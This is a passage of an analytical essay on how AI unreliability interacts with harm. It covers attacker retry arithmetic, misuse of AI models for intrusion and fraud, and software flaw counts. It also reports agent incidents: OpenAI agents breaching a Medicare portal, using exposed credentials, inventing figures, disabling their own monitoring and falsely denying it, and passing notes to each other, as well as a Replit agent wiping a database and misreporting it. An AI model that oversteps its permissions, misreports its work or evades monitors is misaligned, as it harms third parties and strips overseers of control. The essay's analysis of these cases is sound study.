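The formulas assume that attempts are independent, but they often aren't. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task near its limit, at least one of ten tries would succeed 99.9% of the time. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 never succeeded on about a third of those tasks, so ten tries would produce a success on only about two-thirds of them.

But six runs per task are too few to show that a task is impossible for a model. A model with a 10% chance of completing a task would fail all six runs more than half the time. An attacker who kept trying would probably succeed at some of the tasks that look impossible.

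*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports results from ten tries per task for an agent that uses GPT-5 to operate ordinary computer programs. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%. So retrying can help on about 42% of tasks, but on about 22% even ten tries weren't enough. Those failures weren't just bad luck, because if all the tasks were equally hard, an agent that succeeded all ten times on 36% of them would succeed on about 90% of tries and would almost never fail ten times in a row.

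Newer models show the same pattern. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents three times on each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. In one category, the share of tasks that GPT-6 Astra got right at least once equaled the share it got right all three times, so the second and third tries gained nothing.

An attacker can get around this by switching to another model or, more simply, to another victim. If any company will do, the attacker can skip those whose defences always defeat the model. With many targets, success depends on how many are easy to breach.

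Failures can also give the attacker away. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance $a$ of getting the attacker noticed and shut out for good. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,a}$$

If $q$ is 0.5%, an attacker nobody notices will eventually succeed. If one failure in 100 gives them away, their chance of success drops to about one in three. If one failure in ten does, it drops to about one in 20. Fairly modest monitoring can therefore defeat an unreliable attacker who needs to get into one particular place.

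Someone also has to identify the successes. A thousand attempts with a 0.5% success rate produce about five successes. If the agent wrongly reports success on 5% of its failures, the attacker gets about 55 reports of success, and about 50 of them are false. The attacker can test a password in seconds, but checking whether a flask contains a virus takes the laboratory skill that the attacker was short of to begin with.

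Unreliability should therefore protect us when attackers get few tries, lose a lot by failing or can't tell whether they have succeeded. It should protect us very little when, as in much of cybercrime, attackers lose nothing by trying again, learn the result immediately and need to succeed against only one of a million possible victims.

### What attackers have done with models

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which investigates people who misuse Claude, bans them and publishes the cases it finds most notable. We can't tell from those cases how common such attacks are, or what the attackers Anthropic missed are doing.

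Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one criminal who used Claude's coding agent to steal data and demand money for keeping it private, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The victims were whoever an automated internet search turned up, and some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal gave the agent a list of preferred methods but not a whole plan. The agent decided how to get in and which data to take, and used the victims' financial records to work out suitable ransoms.

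A larger operation that September involved more human planning. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved each serious escalation, typically spending two to ten minutes for every one to four hours the AI worked. At that ratio, one person could keep about two dozen intrusions going at once.

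Claude's mistakes slowed this group down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check everything it told them, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

By 2026 several attackers were using software to check their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group had its system retest each reported way in before adding it to the results. A lone activist used different AI models to check one another's findings. A Russian espionage group's agents tested whether security products could detect its malicious software, and rewrote the software until they couldn't. Attackers can do all of this checking out of the victim's sight,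 where a failure does them almost no harm.

The activist, a French speaker, targeted European political parties and the organisations around them, and got inside at least 14 of 42. That is a high rate for one person, and Anthropic credits the AI with letting small groups do what used to take a team. But many attempts were not enough for a group in the same report. The group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, reusing a method that had already worked, in the hope of reaching an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes to that model, and all of them failed.

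Physical work is slower to repeat. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. It could run simulations as often as it liked, but then it had to fire a real rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude why.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looked at a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malicious software, and only 6.5% had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. This roughly fits the arithmetic, since an attacker loses nothing when a program fails on their own computer, while a clumsy move on someone else's can set off an alarm. The difference could also mean that the models of the time weren't very good at working inside live networks.

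The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, partly because more people were asking for help with live intrusions. Better detection may explain some of the rise. The ratings measure how worrying an account's behaviour was, not whether its attacks worked.

More autonomy didn't always mean more damage. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. None of the operations relied on a technique new to defenders. The AI mostly supplied labour, and Anthropic thinks the lower cost makes "previously marginal targets viable".

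### Fraud

Cheap attempts should make up for unreliability most in fraud, where labour is most of the cost. Suppose a successful scam brings in $500. If a person's time makes each attempt cost $5, one target in 100 must fall for it to break even. If a model cuts the cost to five cents, one in 10,000 is enough. The scam can then make more money even if the model is much less convincing than the person it replaces.

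The largest fraud case in Anthropic's 2026 report was a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised their users as entirely human, though about three in four profiles were AI. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personalities exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting. At half a minute per message, the studio would have needed about 250 full-time human staff for those two weeks.

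The operation didn't need much planning from the model because the studio wrote the plan into the model's instructions. These set out a fixed series of stages for each conversation and told the personalities to deny being automated. If a personality said something odd, the studio lost only one customer, and its software tracked which users had begun to suspect. The studio paid people to do what the model couldn't, such as live video calls.

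These figures count conversations, not losses, so we can't tell from them whether the AI was as persuasive as a human fraudster or only cheaper. They also come from one company's investigation of one operation. They are good evidence that a model can replace much of a fraudster's labour, but they give little idea of how much more money people are losing.

Even free attempts can achieve nothing. Anthropic also traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Few real people seem to have engaged with the articles Anthropic examined, although the company stopped the operation early. Readers' attention was limited, and publishing more articles didn't increase it. Dating apps don't have this problem, because the people on them are already looking for someone to talk to.

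### A hundred thousand flaws

If many attempts can make up for a lack of skill anywhere, they should do so in finding software flaws. Anyone can run a copy of a program on their own computer and attack it all day without being noticed, and a crash shows immediately that something worked.

Security researchers give each publicly known flaw a CVE number in a shared catalogue. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted slightly fewer, but still twice its total for 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The June forecast reported in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) was only about two thirds of the number that had arrived by mid-November.

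Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the share at 1.4% for the first half of the year, and at 1.3% (14 of 1,061) for flaws that researchers had found with AI tools. KIberblick's November article still gives 1.4%. The Next Web also reports how many flaws were attacked, and KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts the entries on a list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency.

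| Measure | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws recorded (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 in 2025 | 97,664 by 14 November |
| Share exploited (VulnCheck) | 1.9% in the first half of 2025 | 1.4% in the first half |
| Newly exploited flaws (VulnCheck) | about 450 in the second half of 2025 | 495 in the first half |
| Exploited within 31 days of publication, first half | 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 | about 200 |
| Added to CISA's list | 224 in 2025 | 324 by 27 November |

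The falling share offers limited reassurance, because if AI turns up thousands of obscure flaws that nobody would bother to attack, the share will fall even while attackers do more damage than before. The number of exploited flaws is a better guide, and it rose by 10% over six months on VulnCheck's count and by 45% on CISA's. The most encouraging figure is the number exploited within a month, in the fourth row. It should have jumped if AI were letting attackers exploit new flaws in bulk, and by mid-2026 it hadn't.

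None of these measures counts attacks, since a flaw appears once whether criminals use it against one victim or 10,000. CISA's list also omits many of the flaws that attackers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck set up decoy copies of a medical records program that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. Attacks began within a day of the publication of new flaws in the program, and in 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. CISA's list included none of the flaws involved.

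None of these counts include break-ins that don't need a software flaw. In Anthropic's 2026 report, most of one extortion network's intrusions began with stolen passwords or access keys. One member had downloaded 1.8 million phone apps and automatically searched them for keys that developers had left in the code. The search would be worthwhile even if very few of the apps contained a key.

Volume also creates a problem for attackers. People have published far more code that supposedly exploits known flaws, but much of the AI-generated code doesn't work or is fake, according to VulnCheck's review of the 2025 figures (VulnCheck, 2026). The most common reason VulnCheck's researchers reject a published exploit is that it contains no exploit code at all (Peterson, 2026, *Death By 20,000 PoCs*). An unskilled attacker who collects these files has to work out which are real. That is easier than writing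 an exploit, but it still takes a test machine and some idea of what to look for.

### Defenders can try many times too

Everything that makes software easy to attack by trial and error also makes it easy to search for flaws to repair. Defenders usually have the source code and can start before the program is public. Once everyone has installed a correct repair, every later attempt on that flaw fails for the same reason, so making more attempts doesn't help.

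Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders this head start, letting software companies and open-source projects use its Mythos models to look for flaws. Models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By October, Anthropic had collected more than 29,000 possible flaws in important programs, but people had been able to review only about 6,000 of them. As with the espionage group in 2025, the slow part was checking which results were real.

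Repairs lag even further behind. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's public record as of 2 November, which listed 37,966 findings. Of these, Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. The record had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the previous two months. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not consider them security flaws.

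Some of this criticism goes too far. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) argues that Anthropic's figures don't support part of it, and points out that the record omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck itself credits Anthropic with 442 catalogued flaws, twice the number marked as fixed, so the record probably understates the fixes. But even if the true number of fixes were ten times higher, most of the findings would remain unfixed.

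AI could write the repairs as well, but the feedback is worse there. An attacker knows an attack has worked when it gets them in, while a defender can't be sure a repair has closed every way in, even if it passes all the tests. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program working as before. Often they blocked only some routes, or added a check that satisfied the tests without dealing with the cause. The sample is small and deliberately hard, and newer models may do better. But making many attempts won't help a defender who can't tell which repair is right.

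Then everyone has to install the repair. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites a case in which an attacker built a working attack and aimed it at government systems within nine hours of a flaw's disclosure. Companies took a median of 43 days to repair critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 in 2024. A patient attacker with many targets only has to find machines that haven't been repaired yet.

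So the defenders' reply is right about finding flaws but much less convincing about the rest of the job. The number of early exploits has stayed roughly flat, which suggests that attackers haven't yet taken much advantage of the backlog. They may already have enough old flaws and stolen passwords that a larger supply of new flaws wouldn't change much.

### What would show volume replacing skill

If attackers were making up for less skill with more attempts, the success rate per attempt would fall while the number of victims rose. Attackers would also choose smaller targets, since even a village clinic would be worth five cents of computing. Neither AI companies' data nor counts of software flaws can show whether this is happening. Anthropic sees what people ask Claude to do, but usually not what happens to the victims, and the CVE catalogue doesn't record victims. Police forces and insurers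 have better data because they hear from people who lost money, though they rarely learn how many attempts came before the successful one.

For fraud, an experiment would be more useful than another case study. Researchers could have a model, an experienced fraudster and an amateur write to comparable groups of volunteers, then compare the share of volunteers each one fools and the cost of reaching them. If the model did no better than the amateur but was a hundred times cheaper, its advantage would come from making more attempts rather than from skill. If it matched the experienced fraudster, it would be skilled itself, and the number of attempts would matter much less.

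For hacking, the most telling change would be unskilled attackers succeeding against well-defended targets chosen in advance. An unskilled person with a lot of computing time can already find somebody to rob. But the group that wanted Anthropic's unreleased model had skill, stolen access and more than a dozen routes to try, and still didn't reach it. If beginners started breaking into such targets through repeated attempts, monitoring would no longer be catching their failures in time.

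## How much damage can careless agents do?

When a company uses an agent for its daily work, the agent's failures can be expensive even if nobody meant any harm. The company can't discard them the way an attacker can discard a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that worked.

Some agent accidents take more skill than others. In a blunder, the agent misjudges the situation and does something that doesn't serve its task, like deleting the records it is working on. In other accidents, the agent pursues its task competently but in a way its owners would have forbidden, like breaking into a website to fetch some figures. Only blunders are examples of harm caused by incompetence, because a break-in takes some planning and a worse planner might have failed at it.

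### Two blunders

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without permission. The agent ran a query, got an empty result, wrongly took this as a sign that something had broken, and ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature brought it back. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate the database that agents experiment on from the live one.

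The accident took a single command, so limiting the length of plans would not have prevented it. A backup kept the damage small.

Waymo's driverless cars, which run on driving software rather than a chatbot with tools, also act without supervision among people who never agreed to take part. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The article also reports that, by Waymo's analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles.

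The two findings are compatible because a fleet can be much safer than people on average and still fail in many places at once. If one person drives past the cones into a closure, the next driver will probably do better, but several Waymos entering the same closure suggest a flaw in the program that every car in the fleet shares. The repair therefore has to cover the whole fleet.

### Capable agents doing the wrong thing

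OpenAI has published more detail than most companies about its own agents' misbehaviour. In September 2026 it set out how it would do this in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had described 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Many happened while OpenAI was training or testing models, but several reached other people's systems.

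The best-documented case is from Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released by the government. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, failed, and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server.

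OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, adds that the portal held only non-sensitive information. The repair was slow to start because OpenAI took weeks to report the breach. Its security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but did not tell the Australians until 10 September, by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, then confirmed the weakness and worked on closing it. The prime minister called the episode unacceptable and ordered an urgent review.

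The table lists six more of the published cases. The first three come from Forlini's October article, and the last three from Forlini's earlier *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

| What the agent was working on | What it did |
|---|---|
| A research task | Got past a government website's block and copied 24 years of hospital-bed data |
| Looking up public data | Got into internal systems and changed them |
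| A test task that needed a payment | Paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that it had found in public |
| A question about earnings in a California county | Used exposed credentials without permission, still failed to find the figures, and invented them |
| A question it had already solved by running code | Uploaded a file so that it could cite a web page as its source |
| A task restricted to local files | Put files on public websites so that other agents could read them |

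These cases look different from the Replit accident. In each one, the agent worked around an obstacle solely to complete its task. The agents also had some understanding of the problem. In the wallet case, the agent considered in its written reasoning whether it had permission, then dismissed the question on the grounds that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI rated the hospital data and the changes to internal systems as critical.

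Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, suspects that training taught such behaviour. He was writing about an incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. He argues that when the program that scores a task doesn't notice cheating, it rewards the model anyway, making it more likely to cheat again. The hospital-bed case fits this explanation, since the automated grader marked some of the agent's responses as correct. OpenAI says it has improved its grading since then, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that traffic.

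This list is weak evidence of how common blunders are, because OpenAI wrote the framework to report misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers didn't authorise and wouldn't have wanted. An agent that deleted the wrong file by mistake would probably not be on the list.

Two cases from October are harder to classify. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that switched off automatic alerts to the security team while making a repair. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the workplace chat, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Another agent, while moving a program, removed the program's monitor to match the version it was copying, then told the user that it hadn't.

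OpenAI has not determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. If the agents were following instructions too zealously, these were blunders, since any sensible employee would have understood the purpose of the instruction about messages. The false denial looks worse, but the Replit agent also made a false statement about what it had done, and that seems to have been an error. OpenAI did not count the two cases among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Still, switching off a monitor makes the next accident worse, because people take longer to notice it.

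### Consistent and inconsistent failure

The *Hot Mess* study of January 2026 separated mistakes that a model makes every time (bias) from mistakes that vary between runs (variance). Hägele and colleagues ran each task many times, usually at least 30, and split a model's error accordingly:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the right one, and variance is the scatter around that average. Error-incoherence, the share that comes from variance, is added up over all the tasks $i$:

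$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

Suppose an agent's code passes a coding task's only test in a share $q$ of its runs. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is $q$. The squared bias is then $(1-q)^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$, which add up to $1-q$. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by that total, which equals $q$. It is 0 for an agent that fails every time and 90% for one that passes nine times in ten.

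Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave in situations such as being switched off. On all of these tasks, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more inconsistent their errors were.

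Harder questions also take longer, so difficulty alone could produce that pattern. To check, the researchers compared runs of the same question and found that those with longer-than-usual reasoning were considerably less consistent but about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and, less clearly, more inconsistent on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Making these models bigger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

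Averaging several answers, like the voting in the Tower of Hanoi experiment, reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent usually can't return to where it started and try again.

These results are the basis for their forecast of occasional industrial accidents. There are several reasons to be careful with it.

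Incoherence is measured as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as variance falls. Suppose an old model has an error of 0.40, of which 30% is variance, and a new one has an error of 0.10, of which 60% is variance. The new model is twice as incoherent by this measure, but its variance has halved from 0.12 to 0.06. Its bias has fallen even more, from 0.28 to 0.04, so both kinds of failure have become rarer.

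Bias can also come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. When a model fails a very hard test every time, its error is all bias, but it probably fails because it can't do the task.

The opposite confusion, mistaking purposeful behavior for random malfunction because it varies from run to run, matters more for safety. Suppose an agent does honest work in 99 runs out of 100 and breaks into somebody's server in the other one. Scored on whether it behaved, it has an error-incoherence of 99%. But in that one run, it may have looked for a weakness, found one and used it in pursuit of a single goal. The Medicare breach may well be like this. OpenAI found it by searching billions of runs, so it was rare, yet the agent moved from one health agency to another when its first attempt failed.

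Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks had clear targets and that they saw no meaningful mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, consistent error would dominate as models improve. Bengio gives roughly this explanation for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. So they and Bengio could agree about the theory and disagree only about how well developers reward models in practice. The 2026 incidents suggest that developers have at least sometimes rewarded them badly.

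The models also all date from the first half of 2025, before GPT-5. The link between long reasoning and inconsistent failure may still hold for current models, but someone would need to rerun the experiment to find out, preferably on tasks that last days.

### Plans that work and hurt someone

An agent can plan well but do damage because it overlooks a danger. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this with DESPITE, a set of 12,279 planning tasks for robots. In one task, somebody tells a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. The robot can achieve the goal by leaving the knife on the table or putting it in a drawer, but only the drawer keeps it from the child.

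Each model received a formal description of the actions and the situation, including facts such as the child being near the table. Nobody told it which actions were dangerous. A program then checked whether the plan worked and whether any step triggered a danger.

The researchers measured planning ability, $F$, as the share of tasks for which a model produced a plan that reaches the goal. They measured safety awareness, $SI$, as the share of plans that would avoid danger if every step could go ahead, even where some steps were in fact impossible. The share of tasks completed safely, $S$, turned out to be close to the product of the two:

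$$S \approx F \times SI$$

The share of tasks on which a model both completes the job and causes a danger is therefore roughly $F \times (1 - SI)$. The table uses that formula for every model except Gemini 3 Pro, whose figure comes directly from the paper. The results come from 1,044 of the harder tasks.

| Model | Plan works | Plan avoids danger | Plan works and is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.5% | 41.4% | under 1% |
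| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 52.5% | 52.0% | about 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% | about 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6% | 71.6% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5, at high effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | about 19% |

The small Llama model is almost harmless because almost nothing it proposes would work, so here weak planning does block harm, as the sceptics say. The worst model in the table plans nearly perfectly but has middling awareness of danger. Among the 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to planning ability but only 4.5 to safety awareness. Three reasoning models from OpenAI and Google did much better on awareness, though the researchers couldn't tell which part of the models' training was responsible.

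Avoiding the dangers rarely required thinking far ahead. A safe plan typically needed one more action than the dangerous one. Models found it harder to produce a working plan when the plan had to be longer, but length had much less effect on whether they avoided the danger. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, the researchers added irrelevant actions, of which a real kitchen has many, to the task descriptions. GPT-5-mini still produced working plans almost every time, but its rate of safe completion fell by 23 percentage points.

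The benchmark counts a knife within a child's reach as dangerous, but also salting a dish without tasting it and interrupting a church service, so 28.3% is not an injury rate. The researchers also chose these tasks because other models had found them difficult. Models have changed since November 2025, when the researchers tested the commercial ones.

The benchmark may overstate how much bad planning limits harm. It counts a plan that doesn't work as a failure to complete the task, as if nothing had happened. A real robot would often carry out steps one to three before finding that step four is impossible, and by then the stove may be on. A software agent that deletes the old records and then fails to import the new ones has done more harm than one that never started.

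### What sets the size of an accident

How often an agent goes wrong is only one part of the damage it does. Let $n$ be the number of tasks that all copies of the agent carry out in a day, and $e$ the chance of a serious error on each. An error does damage at a speed $v$ until somebody stops it after a time $t$, but it can't destroy more than $A$, the value of everything the agent has permission to touch. People then restore a share $r$ of what it destroyed. The expected loss per day is

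$$n \times e \times (1-r) \times \min(A,\; v\,t)$$

Suppose a company sells an agent that tidies customers' databases. It has 2,000 customers who each use the agent 50 times a day, which makes 100,000 tasks. Once in every 50,000 tasks the agent starts deleting records that it should keep, so there are two accidents a day. Each customer's records are worth \$1 million. The agent deletes \$20,000 worth a minute, somebody notices after half an hour, and backups restore 95% of what has gone. Changing one thing at a time gives these results:

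| Situation | Loss per accident | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| As described | \$30,000 | \$60,000 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | \$30,000 | \$30,000 |
| The agent deletes ten times as fast | \$50,000 | \$100,000 |
| The agent can reach only a tenth of the records | \$5,000 | \$10,000 |
| Somebody notices within a minute | \$1,000 | \$2,000 |
| There are no backups | \$600,000 | \$1.2 million |

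A better model might halve the company's error rate. Narrower permissions, faster alarms and working backups all make a bigger difference in this example, and they don't depend on the model. The figures are invented, but the real cases have the same structure. Replit's repair reduced what an agent can reach, and its rollback had already raised the share restored. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took almost two months to notice. With a delay that long, the agent's speed hardly matters, and only what it can reach and what it happens to do there limit the damage.

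The formula gives an average, so it doesn't show how accidents cluster. If the 2,000 customers' accidents are independent, ten of them will fall on the same day only about once in 60 years. But if the company sends out an update that makes every copy misread the same date field, all 2,000 databases will start losing records on the same morning. The loss would be \$60 million, as much as in a thousand ordinary days, and probably more, because a support team that can rescue two customers a day can't rescue 2,000, and the restored share would fall. One such update every three years would add about as much to the average as all the ordinary accidents together, although the company might have no warning before it happened.

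Agents differ most from careless employees in that their mistakes can all be the same. Unlike two thousand clerks, who make different mistakes on different days, two thousand copies of one agent may all fail in the same way as soon as they meet the same unusual input, as the Waymos did at the construction site.

### When programs set each other off

Programs can also fail together without sharing any code, because they react to one another. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day.

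In their joint report that September, the American securities and futures regulators traced the fall to a large order in an already nervous market. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about \$4.1 billion, that track the share prices of large American companies. It used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, in which people made some of the decisions, took more than five hours.

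High-speed trading programs bought the first contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts among themselves and others, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. Falling prices then drove other buyers out of the market.

Each program did what its owner had designed it to do, and none was intelligent or had a plan that included a crash. An exchange ended the worst of the crash by automatically pausing the futures market for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from those of minutes before. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader who had been placing large orders that he meant to cancel, so human misconduct may have contributed.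 Even so, no single owner could have found the spiral between the programs by testing only their own.

Agents built on language models can influence one another more flexibly, because they can read what other agents write. In one of OpenAI's September reports, models in training were using an internal software store to post notes for one another. Forlini quotes one that had read the others' notes on a difficult task: "They concur impossible!" It treated their agreement as significant evidence and concluded that its own answer would probably have to be incomplete. If the other agents had made an error, they had now passed it on. This seems to have caused no harm, but a check that relies on several agents reaching the same answer is much less reliable if they have been reading each other's notes.

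### Damage so far

One objection is that the damage so far has been small. Lemkin got the data back. The Medicare agent read some program files, Waymo reported no injuries on the freeways, and the wallet case involved a single payment. People also make such mistakes. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted the wrong database by hand, and several of the company's backup systems turned out not to work. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of data, which is worse than the damage Replit's agent did.

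The objection is right about the typical accident, and there is a good explanation for it. Small accidents lead to repairs. Replit separated its databases and OpenAI cut off its models' access to the live internet during training, so the next agent to make the same mistake should do less harm. If owners extend agents' permissions only as fast as they fix what goes wrong, losses could stay low for a long time.

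Past incidents are a weaker guide to how large an accident could be. Agents have mostly done little damage because of the systems they were in. The portal in Australia held statistics, but the same method would have exposed patient records on a server that held them. Nothing in the published account suggests that the agent avoided sensitive systems, and it had first gone to another health agency looking for non-public data.

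The record is also incomplete. OpenAI publishes its cases voluntarily, and outsiders sometimes report them first. Earlier in September, researchers and journalists had revealed that its agents were using a German wiki as a message board. Most companies that use agents publish nothing. The record also leaves out accidents that nobody has noticed. In October, OpenAI published four cases from June, three of which it had learned of only in August or September.

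Even a billion runs without a disaster would not rule out frequent disasters. By a standard statistical rule, that record would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about three in a billion. At three in a billion, an agent that does 100 million tasks a day would cause a disaster every three or four days. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the record isn't enough to show that. The rule also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, while owners are giving agents more tasks and access to more systems.

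Past experience is therefore most informative about frequent, independent accidents, and so far it is reassuring about those. Accidents with a shared cause are rare by nature, so we can learn little about them from a few quiet years. Insurers face the same problem with earthquakes, and they don't base premiums on last year's claims.

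## Harms that involve no plan by the machine

A model can cause harm without planning anything. A fake photograph or a wrong answer takes it only a few seconds to produce and can hurt someone as soon as a person sees it, whereas an agent has to act before it can cause an accident. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, borrows a distinction from Narayanan and Kapoor between technology that does harm because it works and technology that does harm because it doesn't. A convincing fake video is an example of the first kind. Software that claims to identify criminals from photographs of their faces is an example of the second, and anyone who relied on it would accuse innocent people.

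### Fake pictures of real people

A user can now make a sexual deepfake, a fake sexual picture or video of a real person, with only an ordinary photograph and one request. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The estimate is only a rough guide to the harm, because it includes images of people in swimwear or underwear, and a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. After regulators in several countries objected, X blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way.

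Teenagers also make fake nudes of one another. In a 2025 report by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, about one in 17 of the 1,200 young Americans surveyed said they had been the target of one.

How well the model plans affects neither whether these images get made nor how humiliating they are. The useful defences stop the model from making the image or get websites to remove it. The Take It Down Act, which became American law in May 2025, gives websites 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request, but everyone in a school may have seen it by then.

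Political deepfakes are as easy to make, but their effect is less certain, since a voter has to see the clip, be moved by it and then vote differently. American campaigns first used AI heavily in the 2026 midterm elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted at least 164 ads made or altered with AI by 4 September, up from 33 in May (*At Least \$80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured \$137 million on AI-made ads* that the group had found 220 by 11 October, with more than \$137 million spent on them, compared with under \$50,000 in 2024. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent \$187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

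More than 70% of the 220 videos did not disclose that they used AI. The true share is probably higher, because the Wesleyan researchers found some of the ads by searching for AI disclaimers and so were more likely to miss ads without one. In the September count, 69% of the ads had no disclaimer, but they accounted for 78% of the spending, so campaigns spent about 60% more on the average undisclosed ad than on the average disclosed one.

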